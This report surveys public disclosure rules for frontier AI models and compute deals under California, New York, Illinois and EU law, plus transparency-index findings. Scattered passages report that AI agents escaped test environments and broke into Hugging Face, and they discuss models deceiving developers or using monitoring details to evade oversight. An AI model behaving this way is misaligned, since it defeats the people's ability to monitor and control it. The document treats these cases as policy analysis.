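# Public disclosure of powerful AI model releases and compute agreements

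## What is disclosed, to whom, and when?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability anyone has reached. The same model can write software, explain a blood test and summarise a contract. A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build these models and decide when to put each one to use and who gets it first. Governments have a growing role in those decisions, and they also help decide who gets compute, which is the chips, data centres and electricity needed to train or run the models. Outsiders learn about the models and these decisions when a law requires the developer to disclose them, when the developer chooses to, when a company needs investors, or when somebody leaks the information.

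### Models, compute and the agreements behind them

A model consists largely of weights, an enormous set of numbers that determine the strength of the connections in a network of simple processing units. In training, the network works through examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the network makes mistakes. Because no engineer writes down what the finished model can do, the developer has to test it to find out. Even a developer with nothing to hide must therefore produce many of the facts that a disclosure rule might cover.

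Laws need a more precise threshold than "near the highest capability". Most set it by the amount of computation used in training, counted in floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), and some add a test of cost or company revenue, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine sets of rules and proposals by the Washington think tank CSIS. Computation is a stand-in for capability that a developer can count before anyone knows what the model can do. But a smaller model may turn out to be dangerous, so the European Union also lets regulators designate smaller models directly.

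Pre-training, the stage that gives a model its broad knowledge, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence. Answering customers also takes computation, and the newer "reasoning" models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, use more of it.

Whether developers own their chips or rent them, someone has to order the capacity years before knowing how many customers there will be. A supplier that builds for one large customer wants guaranteed income, so it seeks a take-or-pay commitment, a promise to pay for capacity whether or not the buyer uses it. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* puts Anthropic's commitments for computing and infrastructure since the end of 2025 at $417 billion, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said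 that misjudging growth by a single year could bankrupt the company. There are few suppliers, and two of them, Amazon and Google, have invested in Anthropic, rent it computing power, resell its models and compete with it.

A compute agreement does much to determine who will be able to build a frontier model, and this is mostly settled by the time there is a model to debate.

### One model's life

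Before a model exists, the facts worth knowing are whether the developer has secured computing capacity, whether a training run has begun, how big the run is, and what data goes into it. Developers guard this information closely. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, count early knowledge of a new pre-training run among the information competitors would most want.

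After pre-training, the developer refines the raw model with narrower data and with rewards for good answers, a stage called post-training. The developer's own staff often start using the model before this stage is over. Anthropic has acknowledged that its Mythos model was in wide use inside the company during the later stages of its development. Such use within the company is called internal deployment. An internally deployed model may write the code that trains its successor, generate that successor's training data or check other models for safety, and it may have access to systems that customers cannot use.

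*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines internal deployment as making a system available exclusively to the organisation that built it. Charnock and colleagues object that this leaves out models that customers can also use. Under the exclusive definition, a model is no longer "internally deployed" once outsiders can use it, even though it may still be writing training code for its developer. A broader definition, which counts any use of a model by its own developer, includes these models.

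Charnock and colleagues group what a developer could disclose at this point into capabilities, usage, safety measures and governance. Their questions include how long the model works without a person steering it and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. Stix and colleagues would have the developer write a system card (a report on the model's abilities, tests, risks and safeguards) before internal use begins, and share it with cleared staff and the relevant government agencies. They also expect some of the most capable systems to stay inside the company for their entire working life. A duty to disclose that begins at release would never apply to those systems.

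Government testing may come next or happen at the same time. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body, has agreements to examine models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before public release, and an executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary route for giving the government early access. Officials can then know things about a model that nobody else outside the company knows. The fact that a test took place, what it found, and whether the developer changed anything as a result can each be published or withheld separately. Private experts can also have this kind of inside knowledge. In November 2026, ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* described deals that give outside evaluators access to OpenAI's internal systems, including some unreleased models for one evaluator.

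Before general release, a developer may give a chosen group of customers or agencies access to a model. Anthropic did this with Mythos in April 2026, after the model had reportedly found thousands of software vulnerabilities across major operating systems. A limited release raises new questions about who gets access, who chose them and how long their head start lasts. Most people first hear of a model at its general release, which is also when developers customarily publish a system card. Developers can disclose information earlier, as Anthropic did when it published detailed test results for Mythos and reported the jump in its hacking ability while the model was not yet generally available.

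Developers keep updating models after release and connecting them to new tools and data, so a document written for launch day slowly goes out of date. The order above is only typical. Testing overlaps with training, internal use overlaps with every other stage, and a developer can skip the limited release or never go beyond it.

### The four parts of a disclosure rule

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the state's governor commissioned after vetoing a stricter AI bill, reduces the design of transparency policy to what information is disclosed and to whom. Policymakers must also decide when the recipient must have the information and what happens if the discloser stays silent or lies. *Full Disclosure* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2007), a study of eighteen disclosure policies, also lists the purpose of the rule and who must disclose. For frontier AI, lawmakers usually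 settle who must disclose with the thresholds described above, so the main choices left are content, recipient, timing and consequences.

Specifying what developers must disclose is harder than it looks. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a "specification gap" between a rule's goal and the facts it requires anyone to reveal. If the goal is to let people check whether a developer trained on their personal data, a general description of the dataset is not enough, even if the developer posts it on time. People need some way to look up a particular record.

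The recipient can be the public, a regulator, a legislature, investors or some mixture, and the choice can change the character of a rule. American factory laws of the late nineteenth century made employers report injury rates to the government, not to workers. Fung and colleagues date the first American rule aimed at informing workers about workplace hazards to 1983, when federal regulators made employers tell them about dangerous chemicals. Different recipients may also need different information. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) proposes that facts about development and deployment go only to governments, while facts about risks and safeguards also go to other developers and independent experts.

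Disclosure can be due when an event occurs, such as a release, or on a set date. People can dispute whether an event has occurred, and the discloser often gets to decide. A set date is harder to evade but can fall months after the event that mattered. For test scores on internal models, Charnock and colleagues combine the two, with a report due at each major update or every ninety days, whichever comes sooner.

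A penalty has little effect unless someone can detect the breach, a problem Shen and colleagues call the "enforcement gap." Their example is that nobody can tell by questioning a finished model whether the people whose data went into it consented. A false statement about consent could go uncorrected until a worker or data supplier complained.

A law can be strict about what developers must disclose and still let them disclose nothing, if the deadline depends on an event that may never happen. Suppose a law requires developers to give a regulator the complete results of every dangerous-capability test, including raw logs, or face a fine of a tenth of annual revenue. The report is due thirty days after a model's "general release". A developer finishes a model in January, starts using it for its own research in February and sells access to forty chosen companies in June. By the following winter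 it has a better model, and it retires the old one without ever offering it to the public. The developer can legally report nothing about the old model, because it never had a general release.

### The case for disclosure

The first argument for disclosure is consent, which matters even if disclosure makes no one safer. People who impose a serious risk on others owe them an account of it and a say in it. With many products, each person can decide whether to accept the risk, as when a smoker who knows the danger stops. *The California Report* points out that nobody can opt out of AI's effects on a whole society once it is in wide use. People can consent to those effects only collectively, through elections and legislatures, and they cannot consent to something they have not heard of. On this view, even an accurate notice fails its purpose if it arrives after the decision.

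One argument for disclosure is that it lets outsiders check developers, who know the most about their models but also profit from them. Tobacco companies had a similar conflict of interest, and they paid for campaigns to make the harm of smoking look uncertain while their own research confirmed it. Developers acting in good faith can also miss problems. Charnock and colleagues cite a researcher at METR, an independent evaluation group, who spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents and found several vulnerabilities new to the company. Disclosure can also give lawmakers evidence while there is still time to use it. They face what *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) calls an evidence dilemma, in which early rules may entrench bad policy and late ones may leave society exposed.

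Some people need information about a release or agreement so that they can act on it. Fung and colleagues give the example of factory closures. When workers and local officials could not find out that a plant was about to shut, they could neither contest the decision nor prepare for it. A model that finds thousands of flaws in software puts every hospital and bank running that software in a similar position, as does a data centre that will draw as much power as a town for the people who live near it. These people may need only a date and a rough description, but they need them early, because more detail later does not make up for the weeks they lost.

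The oldest argument for disclosure in law is that it keeps markets honest. By 1932 shares on the New York Stock Exchange had lost 83 per cent of their value, and congressional hearings uncovered inflated earnings, insider trading and secret deals. Franklin Roosevelt took up Louis Brandeis's view that sunlight is the best disinfectant, and Congress required public companies to report their finances in a standard form, as Fung, Graham and Weil (2002) recount in *The Political Economy of Transparency*. Investors who cannot tell a sound company from an unsound one will misprice both and put capital in the wrong place. Compute agreements strengthen this argument. When a compute supplier also owns shares in its customer, the customer can use the supplier's investment to pay for renting its compute, and an outsider who sees only the totals cannot tell how much demand comes from anyone else. Pension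 savers may be exposed to that risk without knowing the agreement exists.

### The case for secrecy

Published information reaches everyone, including the people a safeguard exists to stop, and it cannot be withdrawn. An attacker who reads how a developer filters requests for help with a weapon learns what they have to get around. The same is true of a thief who reads about the defences around a model's weights, and who could then run a stolen copy without any safeguards. Charnock and colleagues add a recipient that older industries did not have to consider. A misaligned model, meaning one that pursues aims its developer did not intend, might use what it learns about the monitoring to evade it. *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (2026) notes that developers invoke safety and security as grounds for limiting transparency. The argument is convenient for them, but it can still be correct.

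Trade secrets protect the incentive to do expensive research. A developer may pay for a long series of failed experiments before it finds a method that works, and a rival that learns the method from a disclosure gets the result without the failures. Seemingly dull facts can also reveal secrets. The split of computing power between customers and internal research reveals strategy, and a list of the tasks a model performs inside the company can reveal a use that nobody else had thought of. *International AI Safety Report 2026* criticizes at some length how little outsiders know, but accepts that limits on disclosure are sometimes necessary to protect trade secrets.

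A subtler argument for confidentiality is that it encourages candour, so the regulator learns more. An engineer with a half-formed worry about a model can raise it with an official who will keep it confidential. If the same note will appear in a newspaper or a lawsuit, a lawyer rewrites it first, and the official receives something accurate but useless. Anthropic gave METR existing internal documents for a review of sabotage risk and answered its questions in writing and in conversation. It is hard to imagine the same exchange taking place in public. Where only the regulator can act on a warning, disclosing everything to the public may make the public less safe.

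A final concern is that disclosure could speed up rivals. This often involves the same facts as the trade-secrets argument, but the harm falls on the public. Charnock and colleagues warn that if a company reveals that it has moved a large part of its compute to AI systems that do AI research, its competitors may feel compelled to follow. Competitors in a hurry have a reason to cut their testing short. The announcement need not include technical details, since knowing that something is possible and that someone else is already doing it can be enough to make a cautious firm stop waiting. Governments watching each other's data centres could reason the same way and start a race without wanting one.

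## What must developers publish when they release a frontier model?

Lawmakers have mostly handled the conflict between disclosure and secrecy by dividing information between the public and the government. Under the four main sets of rules, a developer publishes its general safety policy and some account of its tests or training data, and sends more sensitive material to a government agency in confidence. Reports about a particular model become public only when outsiders get access to that model. None of the four requires a developer to tell the public about a model it keeps entirely for itself.

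California acted first. Its governor signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). New York and Illinois used most of its wording in laws that take effect in 2027. The European Union's AI Act covers more models and requires developers to disclose far more to the regulator than to the public.

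### SB 53 step by step

SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations or has started a training run intended to exceed that. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total, according to the statute's text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), so a developer cannot stay under the threshold by splitting training into stages. If the developer and its affiliates had more than $500 million in combined revenue in the previous calendar year, it is a "large frontier developer" and has most of the duties.

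A large developer must first publish a safety framework, its policy for handling catastrophic risk. The Act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also help with a weapon of mass destruction, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evade control. The framework must explain how the developer decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, what it does about them, how it protects unreleased weights and how it manages risks from internal use.

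The developer sets its own thresholds, and the Act requires it to comply with the framework it has written. This gives companies a reason to write vaguely, because vague commitments are harder to breach. A developer that materially changes its framework has thirty days to publish the new version with a justification. It could relax a rule, release a model under the relaxed rule and publish the justification a few weeks later.

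The next document is the transparency report, which a developer must publish before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. Every frontier developer must include some basic information, most of which users would quickly learn from the model itself: the developer's website, a way to contact it, the model's release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use.

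Only large developers must publish the more useful part of the report, which summarises their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, how far they involved outside evaluators and what else they did to follow their framework. A system card that contains this information is enough. The Act requires only summaries, so developers can leave out the raw test results. They also do not have to publish how much computation they used in training.

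That last omission is awkward because the computation figure determines who is covered. No provision requires a developer to tell California that it has crossed 10²⁶ operations. The state has to infer this from a company's publication of a framework, or from outside estimates if the company hasn't published one. The legislature seems to have seen the problem, because it told the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions every year and to consider whether anyone other than the developer can verify who falls under them.

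Every three months, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from internal use of its own models. The developer can choose another "reasonable" schedule by telling the office in writing. The summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. A developer that made no such assessment in a given quarter has nothing to summarise, although its framework must describe how it assesses these risks.

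Developers must also report a "critical safety incident" to the office within fifteen days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within twenty-four hours. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, or harm large enough to meet the catastrophic-risk definition. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring can count even if nobody is hurt, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. These reports are confidential too, but from 2027 the office must produce an annual report with anonymised totals.

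Developers may redact their published documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe what kind of material each redaction removes and justify removing it, but they can shorten the explanation if a full one would reveal the secret. They must also keep the unredacted text for five years. The Act does not require them to send that text to the state, and it does not assign any official to check whether a redaction was necessary.

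A large developer faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state's attorney general can sue to recover. That is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold, and a smaller share for larger companies. Smaller frontier developers must also publish the basic transparency report, but the penalty clause does not mention them. The attorney general may not suspect a violation without a tip from inside the company, and the Act protects some employees who provide one.

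### What New York and Illinois changed

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, after negotiating changes with legislators. She signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended law uses California's thresholds and requires almost the same transparency report. It does not cover companies that only host, use or build on other people's models, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

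Most of the differences give the regulator more power. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, in the Assembly text of the amendment, gives a developer seventy-two hours to report a critical safety incident, counted from when it knows enough to reasonably believe one has occurred. A developer that wants to report on internal use less often than every three months needs the regulator's agreement. The regulator is a new office within the Department of Financial Services, and it can consider further reporting or publication requirements by regulation. New York could therefore come to require much more than California without passing another statute.

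New York also requires a large developer to file a disclosure statement before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state. A privately held company must list everyone who owns 5 per cent or more of it. The office publishes the names of the developers that have filed, so people can see which companies the law covers before any release. The statute does not require developers to identify a particular model in the statement or the amount of computation used to develop it.

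New York's maximum penalties are somewhat unclear. The Assembly text sets a maximum of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, which describes the law as amended by the Senate bill, gives a maximum of $1 million per violation.

Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. Illinois is the first state to make developers hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The audits begin in 2028. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer cannot make the fee depend on the result. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the disclosure rules and its own framework, and must have access to unredacted versions of everything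 the developer published.

This partly fixes the weakness in California's redaction rule, because an outside auditor reads the redacted passages. But Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* lets the developer make the auditor read them on its premises and ban note-taking. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report within thirty days of receiving it, and state agencies are also entitled only to a redacted copy. An auditor who thought the developer had hidden too much could say so in the report, but the developer would then decide, within the statute's limits, how much of that passage to redact.

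Congress has not overridden any of these laws. As of 2 December 2026, there was still no comprehensive federal legislation (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026). President Trump has issued an executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Federal Trade Commission has proposed a policy statement saying that federal rules displace some of them. Neither is a statute (Broadband Breakfast, *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026).

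The main bill in the House, the FRONTIER Act, would originally have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which together cover most of what SB 53 does. In November one of the bill's two sponsors published a plan to let stricter state laws stand, although the full text was not yet out, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). SB 53 already does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency, so a confidentiality clause in a defence contract might excuse the developer from publishing part of a transparency report.

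### What the EU regulator learns and the public does not

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" once its training has used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, regardless of the developer's revenue. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Since developers plan their computing capacity well ahead, they will often know while the model is still in training. This duty comes closest, among the four sets of rules, to giving a government advance notice of a powerful new model. The notice is not public. The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk, but it has to protect trade secrets.

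The European Commission's AI Office can also obtain the amount of computation used to train a model, a figure that the American states never require. Providers of general-purpose models must document it along with each model's datasets, technical design and energy use, among other things. Under the EU's Code of Practice, they keep this documentation for at least ten years and show it to the AI Office on request, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. They may publish the documentation, but they are required to publish only a summary of the content used to train the model.

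The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* is a voluntary way to show compliance with the Act, and a developer that does not sign it must satisfy the Commission another way. Its Safety and Security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) applies only to the few companies whose models carry systemic risk. A signatory gives the AI Office its full safety framework. It also submits a "Model Report" on the model's risks, test results and safeguards, normally by the time it places the model on the EU market.

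The public gets much less under the chapter. Signatories publish summaries of the framework and the Model Report only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they can leave out details that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. On paper, this requires less public disclosure than California's SB 53, under which large developers must publish their summaries in every case. But the AI Office should already have any passage that a developer withholds from the public in Europe, while in California a withheld passage may never leave the company.

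The Code also gives developers between two and fifteen days to make their first report of a serious incident, depending on the harm. They have two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, and fifteen for harms such as serious damage to property. Breaking the rules can cost a developer up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million.

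### How the Commission has used its powers

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents from a developer, evaluate the model itself if they are inadequate, and impose fines. It can also tell a developer to restrict a model or take it off the market.

The Commission sent its first formal requests for information within weeks. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August, and Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* to 24 August. One set concerned security, outside evaluation and monitoring models after release. The Commission did not name the recipients, though its vice-president for technology, Henna Virkkunen, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. The other set went to more than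 thirty companies that had neither published the required summary of their training content nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office.

The harder test concerns models that escaped from their testing environments. During a test, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Anthropic reported similar events. On 6 November the Commission sent both companies further questions, including how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. Virkkunen said that the companies had filed incident reports, but that her officials lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She added that the companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. Shorter reporting deadlines would not help much with that, because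 a deadline runs from when the developer finds out.

Whether the Act applied to these incidents is disputed. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers contest the Act's reach, and that some argue it covers only models already on the market. A Commission official told reporters that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act would apply if a model got out of the test environment and affected the EU market. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* calls this a broad interpretation that could lead to the first legal fights over the Act. It would also be an odd rule for developers, because their duties during testing would depend on whether the model got out and affected the market.

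### One release under four laws

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Start date** | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 2028 | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
| **Who is covered** | Developers training above 10²⁶ operations; most duties need revenue above $500m | Same | Same | All general-purpose models; extra duties above 10²⁵ operations or by designation; no revenue test |
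| **What the public gets** | Safety framework; transparency report | Same, with a more detailed framework | Same, plus a redacted audit report | Summary of training content; summaries of framework and Model Report where necessary |
| **What goes to an authority** | Summaries of internal-use risk; incident reports | Same, plus a statement of ownership and contacts | Same as New York | Threshold notice; training compute on request; full framework and Model Report; incident reports |
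| **Deadline at release** | Before or at deployment | Same | Same | Normally by placing on the EU market |
| **Deadline for incidents** | 15 days; 24 hours if life is at risk | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is at risk | Same as New York | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| **Permitted redactions** | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, other laws; developer must give reasons | Same | Same, but the auditor sees the full text | Public summaries can omit security and commercial details; AI Office gets the full text |
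| **Maximum penalty** | $1m per violation | $1m, then $3m for later violations (accounts differ) | $1m, then $3m for later violations | €15m or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

Suppose a large developer with offices in all three states finishes a model in early 2027. It used more than 10²⁶ operations to train the model, and it has signed the whole EU Code. In March, its staff start using the model to write software. In April, it gives fifty partner companies access, and in June it opens the model to everyone.

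In March the developer does not have to publish anything about the model. Its California framework should already be online, and New York requires one too. Both frameworks must cover the decision to use a model "extensively" inside the company. Neither law defines that word, and a developer could reasonably disagree with an official about whether use by two hundred engineers is extensive. If the developer assesses the catastrophic risk from this use, it sends a summary to the agencies in all three states at the next quarterly date or on another permitted schedule. In New York and Illinois it must already have filed its disclosure statement.

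The Commission should have heard about the model before March, because training crossed the EU threshold long before it reached 10²⁶ operations. It is unclear whether other EU rules apply. The AI Act excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Its recitals suggest that purely internal use is usually excluded too, unless the use is essential to a product or service for others or affects people's rights. If the developer's engineers use the model to write code for a product with European customers, there are arguments both for and against applying the rules. The official's statement about testing does not settle the question, because these engineers are no longer testing the model but using it for their work.

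The American transparency reports are probably due in April. All three state laws define deployment as making a model available to a third party for use, with no minimum number of users, so giving access to fifty partners is enough. The laws exempt access whose "primary purpose" is developing or evaluating the model. Security firms looking for holes in their own software are using the model, but if the partners are running trials and sending back their findings, the developer can say that they are evaluating it. Many early-access programmes do both, and the statutes contain no test for deciding which purpose is primary. The developer makes that judgement initially, and it knows that it can publish two months later if it classifies the access as evaluation.

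Unlike California and New York, Illinois also exempts access for "researching" the model, so a programme for fifty university laboratories might need a report in California and New York but not in Illinois. None of the three states defines "third party", so a developer that lends its model to another company under the same owner could argue that the other company is not a third party.

From 2027, Illinois requires a large developer's transparency report to summarise the risk assessments carried out under its framework, but it does not require the developer to have a framework until 2028. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* confirms that the law takes effect in January 2027, with some obligations delayed for a year. The developer will already have a framework because the other two states require one, so it would probably use the same report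 everywhere. The statute does not settle whether Illinois could penalise it for omitting the summaries.

The developer's EU duties in April depend on who the partners are. If the developer, as part of its business, supplies the model to at least one of them for use in the EU, even free of charge, it has very likely placed the model on the market. It must then send the full Model Report to the AI Office and publish the summary of training content. If all fifty are American companies using the model only in the United States, those duties don't apply until June. Europeans could still read the California report in April, since the developer must publish it on its website.

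By June everyone can use the model, but the state laws may require nothing new. If the developer published its transparency reports in April, it must publish another only for a "substantially modified version", and its own framework describes how it decides whether a modification is substantial. The April report must state the model's release date and any generally applicable restrictions on its use. It does not have to name the fifty partners or explain why the developer chose them, and it is unclear whether "release date" means the day the partners got access in April or the day everyone else did in June. If the developer treated the April access as evaluation, all three state reports are due in June, and the public can first read the risk test results on the day the model becomes available to everyone.

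## How complete are the documents developers publish?

Developers publish a good deal about what their models can do and what customers may use them for, but much less about how they built the models and what happens after release. The best measurements come from 2025, before the American laws took effect, so they mostly show what companies chose to disclose. These measurements also cover only whether a company has stated something, while the main disputes of 2026 have been about whether companies' statements were true and whether the companies kept to them.

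### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

A foundation model is a general-purpose model that other products can build on. Frontier models are foundation models, as are many weaker ones. Researchers from Stanford and other American universities have scored foundation model companies on transparency three times since 2023. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025), covers thirteen companies and the flagship model each had in May 2025, such as OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and xAI's Grok 3.

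The index has a hundred questions, or "indicators", each worth one point. Thirty-four cover what went into the model, including data, computing power, energy and money. Thirty cover the model itself, such as the risks the company tested for and which outsiders tested it before release. The other thirty-six cover its use, including the rules for customers and the five largest government contracts.

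The researchers asked 23 companies to submit a report answering their questions, and seven agreed. Microsoft, Nvidia and Apple were among those that declined. One company said it did not see itself as an AI developer, and another said its team was too busy. The researchers then used public documents to answer the questions for six important companies that had not submitted a report, including Anthropic and xAI. Two people scored every answer independently and agreed 89.4 per cent of the time. Each company then saw its draft score and could correct it or disclose more, which raised the average score by almost ten points.

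Developers scored an average of 40.69 out of 100 on the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney, which makes an image generator, each scored 14.

| Subject of the questions | Points available | Average | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What went into the model | 34 | 9.2 | 0 | 34 |
| The model and its release | 30 | 13.8 | 5 | 28 |
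| Use and effects after release | 36 | 17.8 | 7 | 33 |

Nine questions cover computing power and its environmental impact, including how much computation the final training run took, who supplied the hardware and how the company divides its computing power among its teams. Nine of the thirteen companies named their hardware supplier, the only fact about inputs that a large majority disclosed. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each scored three points or fewer out of 34 for inputs, and Mistral and Midjourney scored none.

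The average score for use and effects is higher, but companies can earn many of those points with documents they need anyway, such as an acceptable use policy. They disclose far less about how many people use a model, what people use it for and who the largest customers are. Wan and colleagues rank usage and economic impact among the most opaque topics, along with training data and computation. A legislator probably could not learn how much a government department relied on a particular model from the developer's published documents.

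Companies disclosed more about their tests of abilities and risks, but often gave too little detail for others to repeat them. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions. A model trained on the test questions can score well without the ability the test is supposed to measure, so readers can't tell how well a published score reflects that ability.

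Some companies clearly can disclose much more. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* gave the four companies that sell mainly to other businesses about five times as many points for inputs, on average, as the rest. This may be because a business customer, such as a bank, asks where the training data came from before it signs a contract, while someone using a free chatbot doesn't. Yet one company that refused to take part had argued that this kind of transparency was unsuitable for a business that sells to enterprises.

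The largest American developers scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but gain little from a high one. Anthropic scored slightly higher than OpenAI without submitting a report. It earned nearly every point that OpenAI did, missing those for a programme that rewards people who find flaws and a policy on keeping and deleting data.

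Every point in the totals has the same weight, so disclosing how much water a training run used counts as much as disclosing the results of risk tests. IBM's score therefore means that it answered nearly all the questions, but the score is weak evidence of whether its models are safer than anyone else's.

A company can also earn a point without revealing the relevant fact. A developer that rents its computers may not know how much energy they used, so the index gives it the point if it says so and names the supplier that does know. The index generally also gives the point if a contract forbids disclosure and the developer is clear about the restriction. This is fair to the developer, since it cannot publish what it doesn't have, but the public still doesn't get the figure. As more developers rent capacity under confidential agreements, the score could overstate what outsiders can learn about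 compute.

Scores for the six companies that did not submit a report may be too low, because the researchers could have missed relevant information. The researchers also had an AI agent search for information about these companies. The agent found relevant material that the researchers had missed for an average of thirteen questions per company, and the researchers found material that the agent had missed for an average of eight. Most of the agent's extra finds concerned use after release, where information was scattered across many pages. Ordinary customers have little chance of finding disclosures that specialists can miss after weeks of searching.

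### Did companies become less transparent?

The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and about 41 in 2025. The researchers changed their methods in both 2024 and 2025, so these scores don't by themselves show that companies became more open and then less open.

In 2024 the researchers began asking companies to submit reports, and companies disclosed new information in them on an average of 16.6 questions each. In 2025 the researchers rewrote the questions, adding 55 new ones and leaving only nine unchanged. Some questions became stricter. For example, a company could previously earn a point for a vague description of a model's abilities, but now had to list the abilities it had specifically trained the model to have. The 2025 edition also scored some companies for the first time, including xAI, which tied for last place.

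Comparing only the companies scored both times removes the effect of the newcomers, but not of the new questions. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline* reports that Meta's score fell from 60 to 31, and Wan and colleagues report that OpenAI lost fourteen points, Google six, Anthropic five and Amazon two. Harder questions could easily explain the smaller falls, but they are less likely to be the only reason Meta's score halved, since Amazon's barely changed.

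Facts that don't depend on the scoring are better evidence of a decline. In 2024 the researchers contacted 19 companies and 14 submitted reports, but in 2025 they contacted 23 and only 7 did. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, published the computation, energy use and carbon emissions of its 2024 model but not of its 2025 model, even though its overall score was among the highest. Some companies did become less open, but the 17-point fall is a poor measure of how much.

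### Studies of model cards

Many developers call their system cards model cards, especially when they publish a model's weights for anyone to download. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined a hundred model cards on Hugging Face and rated the completeness of each in eleven categories on a three-level scale. More than 90 per cent of the cards covered the model's architecture, test scores and computing requirements. Several categories that matter more for safety appeared in fewer than half. More than 80 per cent contained nothing on interpretability, the study of how a model arrives at its answers.

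That last figure may reflect a lack of research more than secrecy. A small team that has never studied how its model works has no findings to withhold. A count of missing sections doesn't distinguish a developer that ran a test and kept the result quiet from one that never ran it. The two cases need different remedies, because a disclosure rule can get an existing result published, but only a testing requirement can get a missing test run.

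*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) searched model cards for safety-related words and compared developers. Whether a card contained these words depended more on who wrote it than on the model's popularity or technical features. Downloads did not predict how complete a card was, so a widely used model may have a less complete card than one few people use.

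The same paper finds that safety sections often consist of general disclaimers, such as a warning that the model may produce harmful content, without explaining how the developer tested for it or when the safeguards fail. A keyword search would count such a disclaimer as a safety disclosure, so it can overstate how informative a card is. The paper also notes that many cards omit which other models the developer used to train the one described. A model trained on another model's answers may have picked up that model's patterns of refusing or complying, and without this information users can't trace them.

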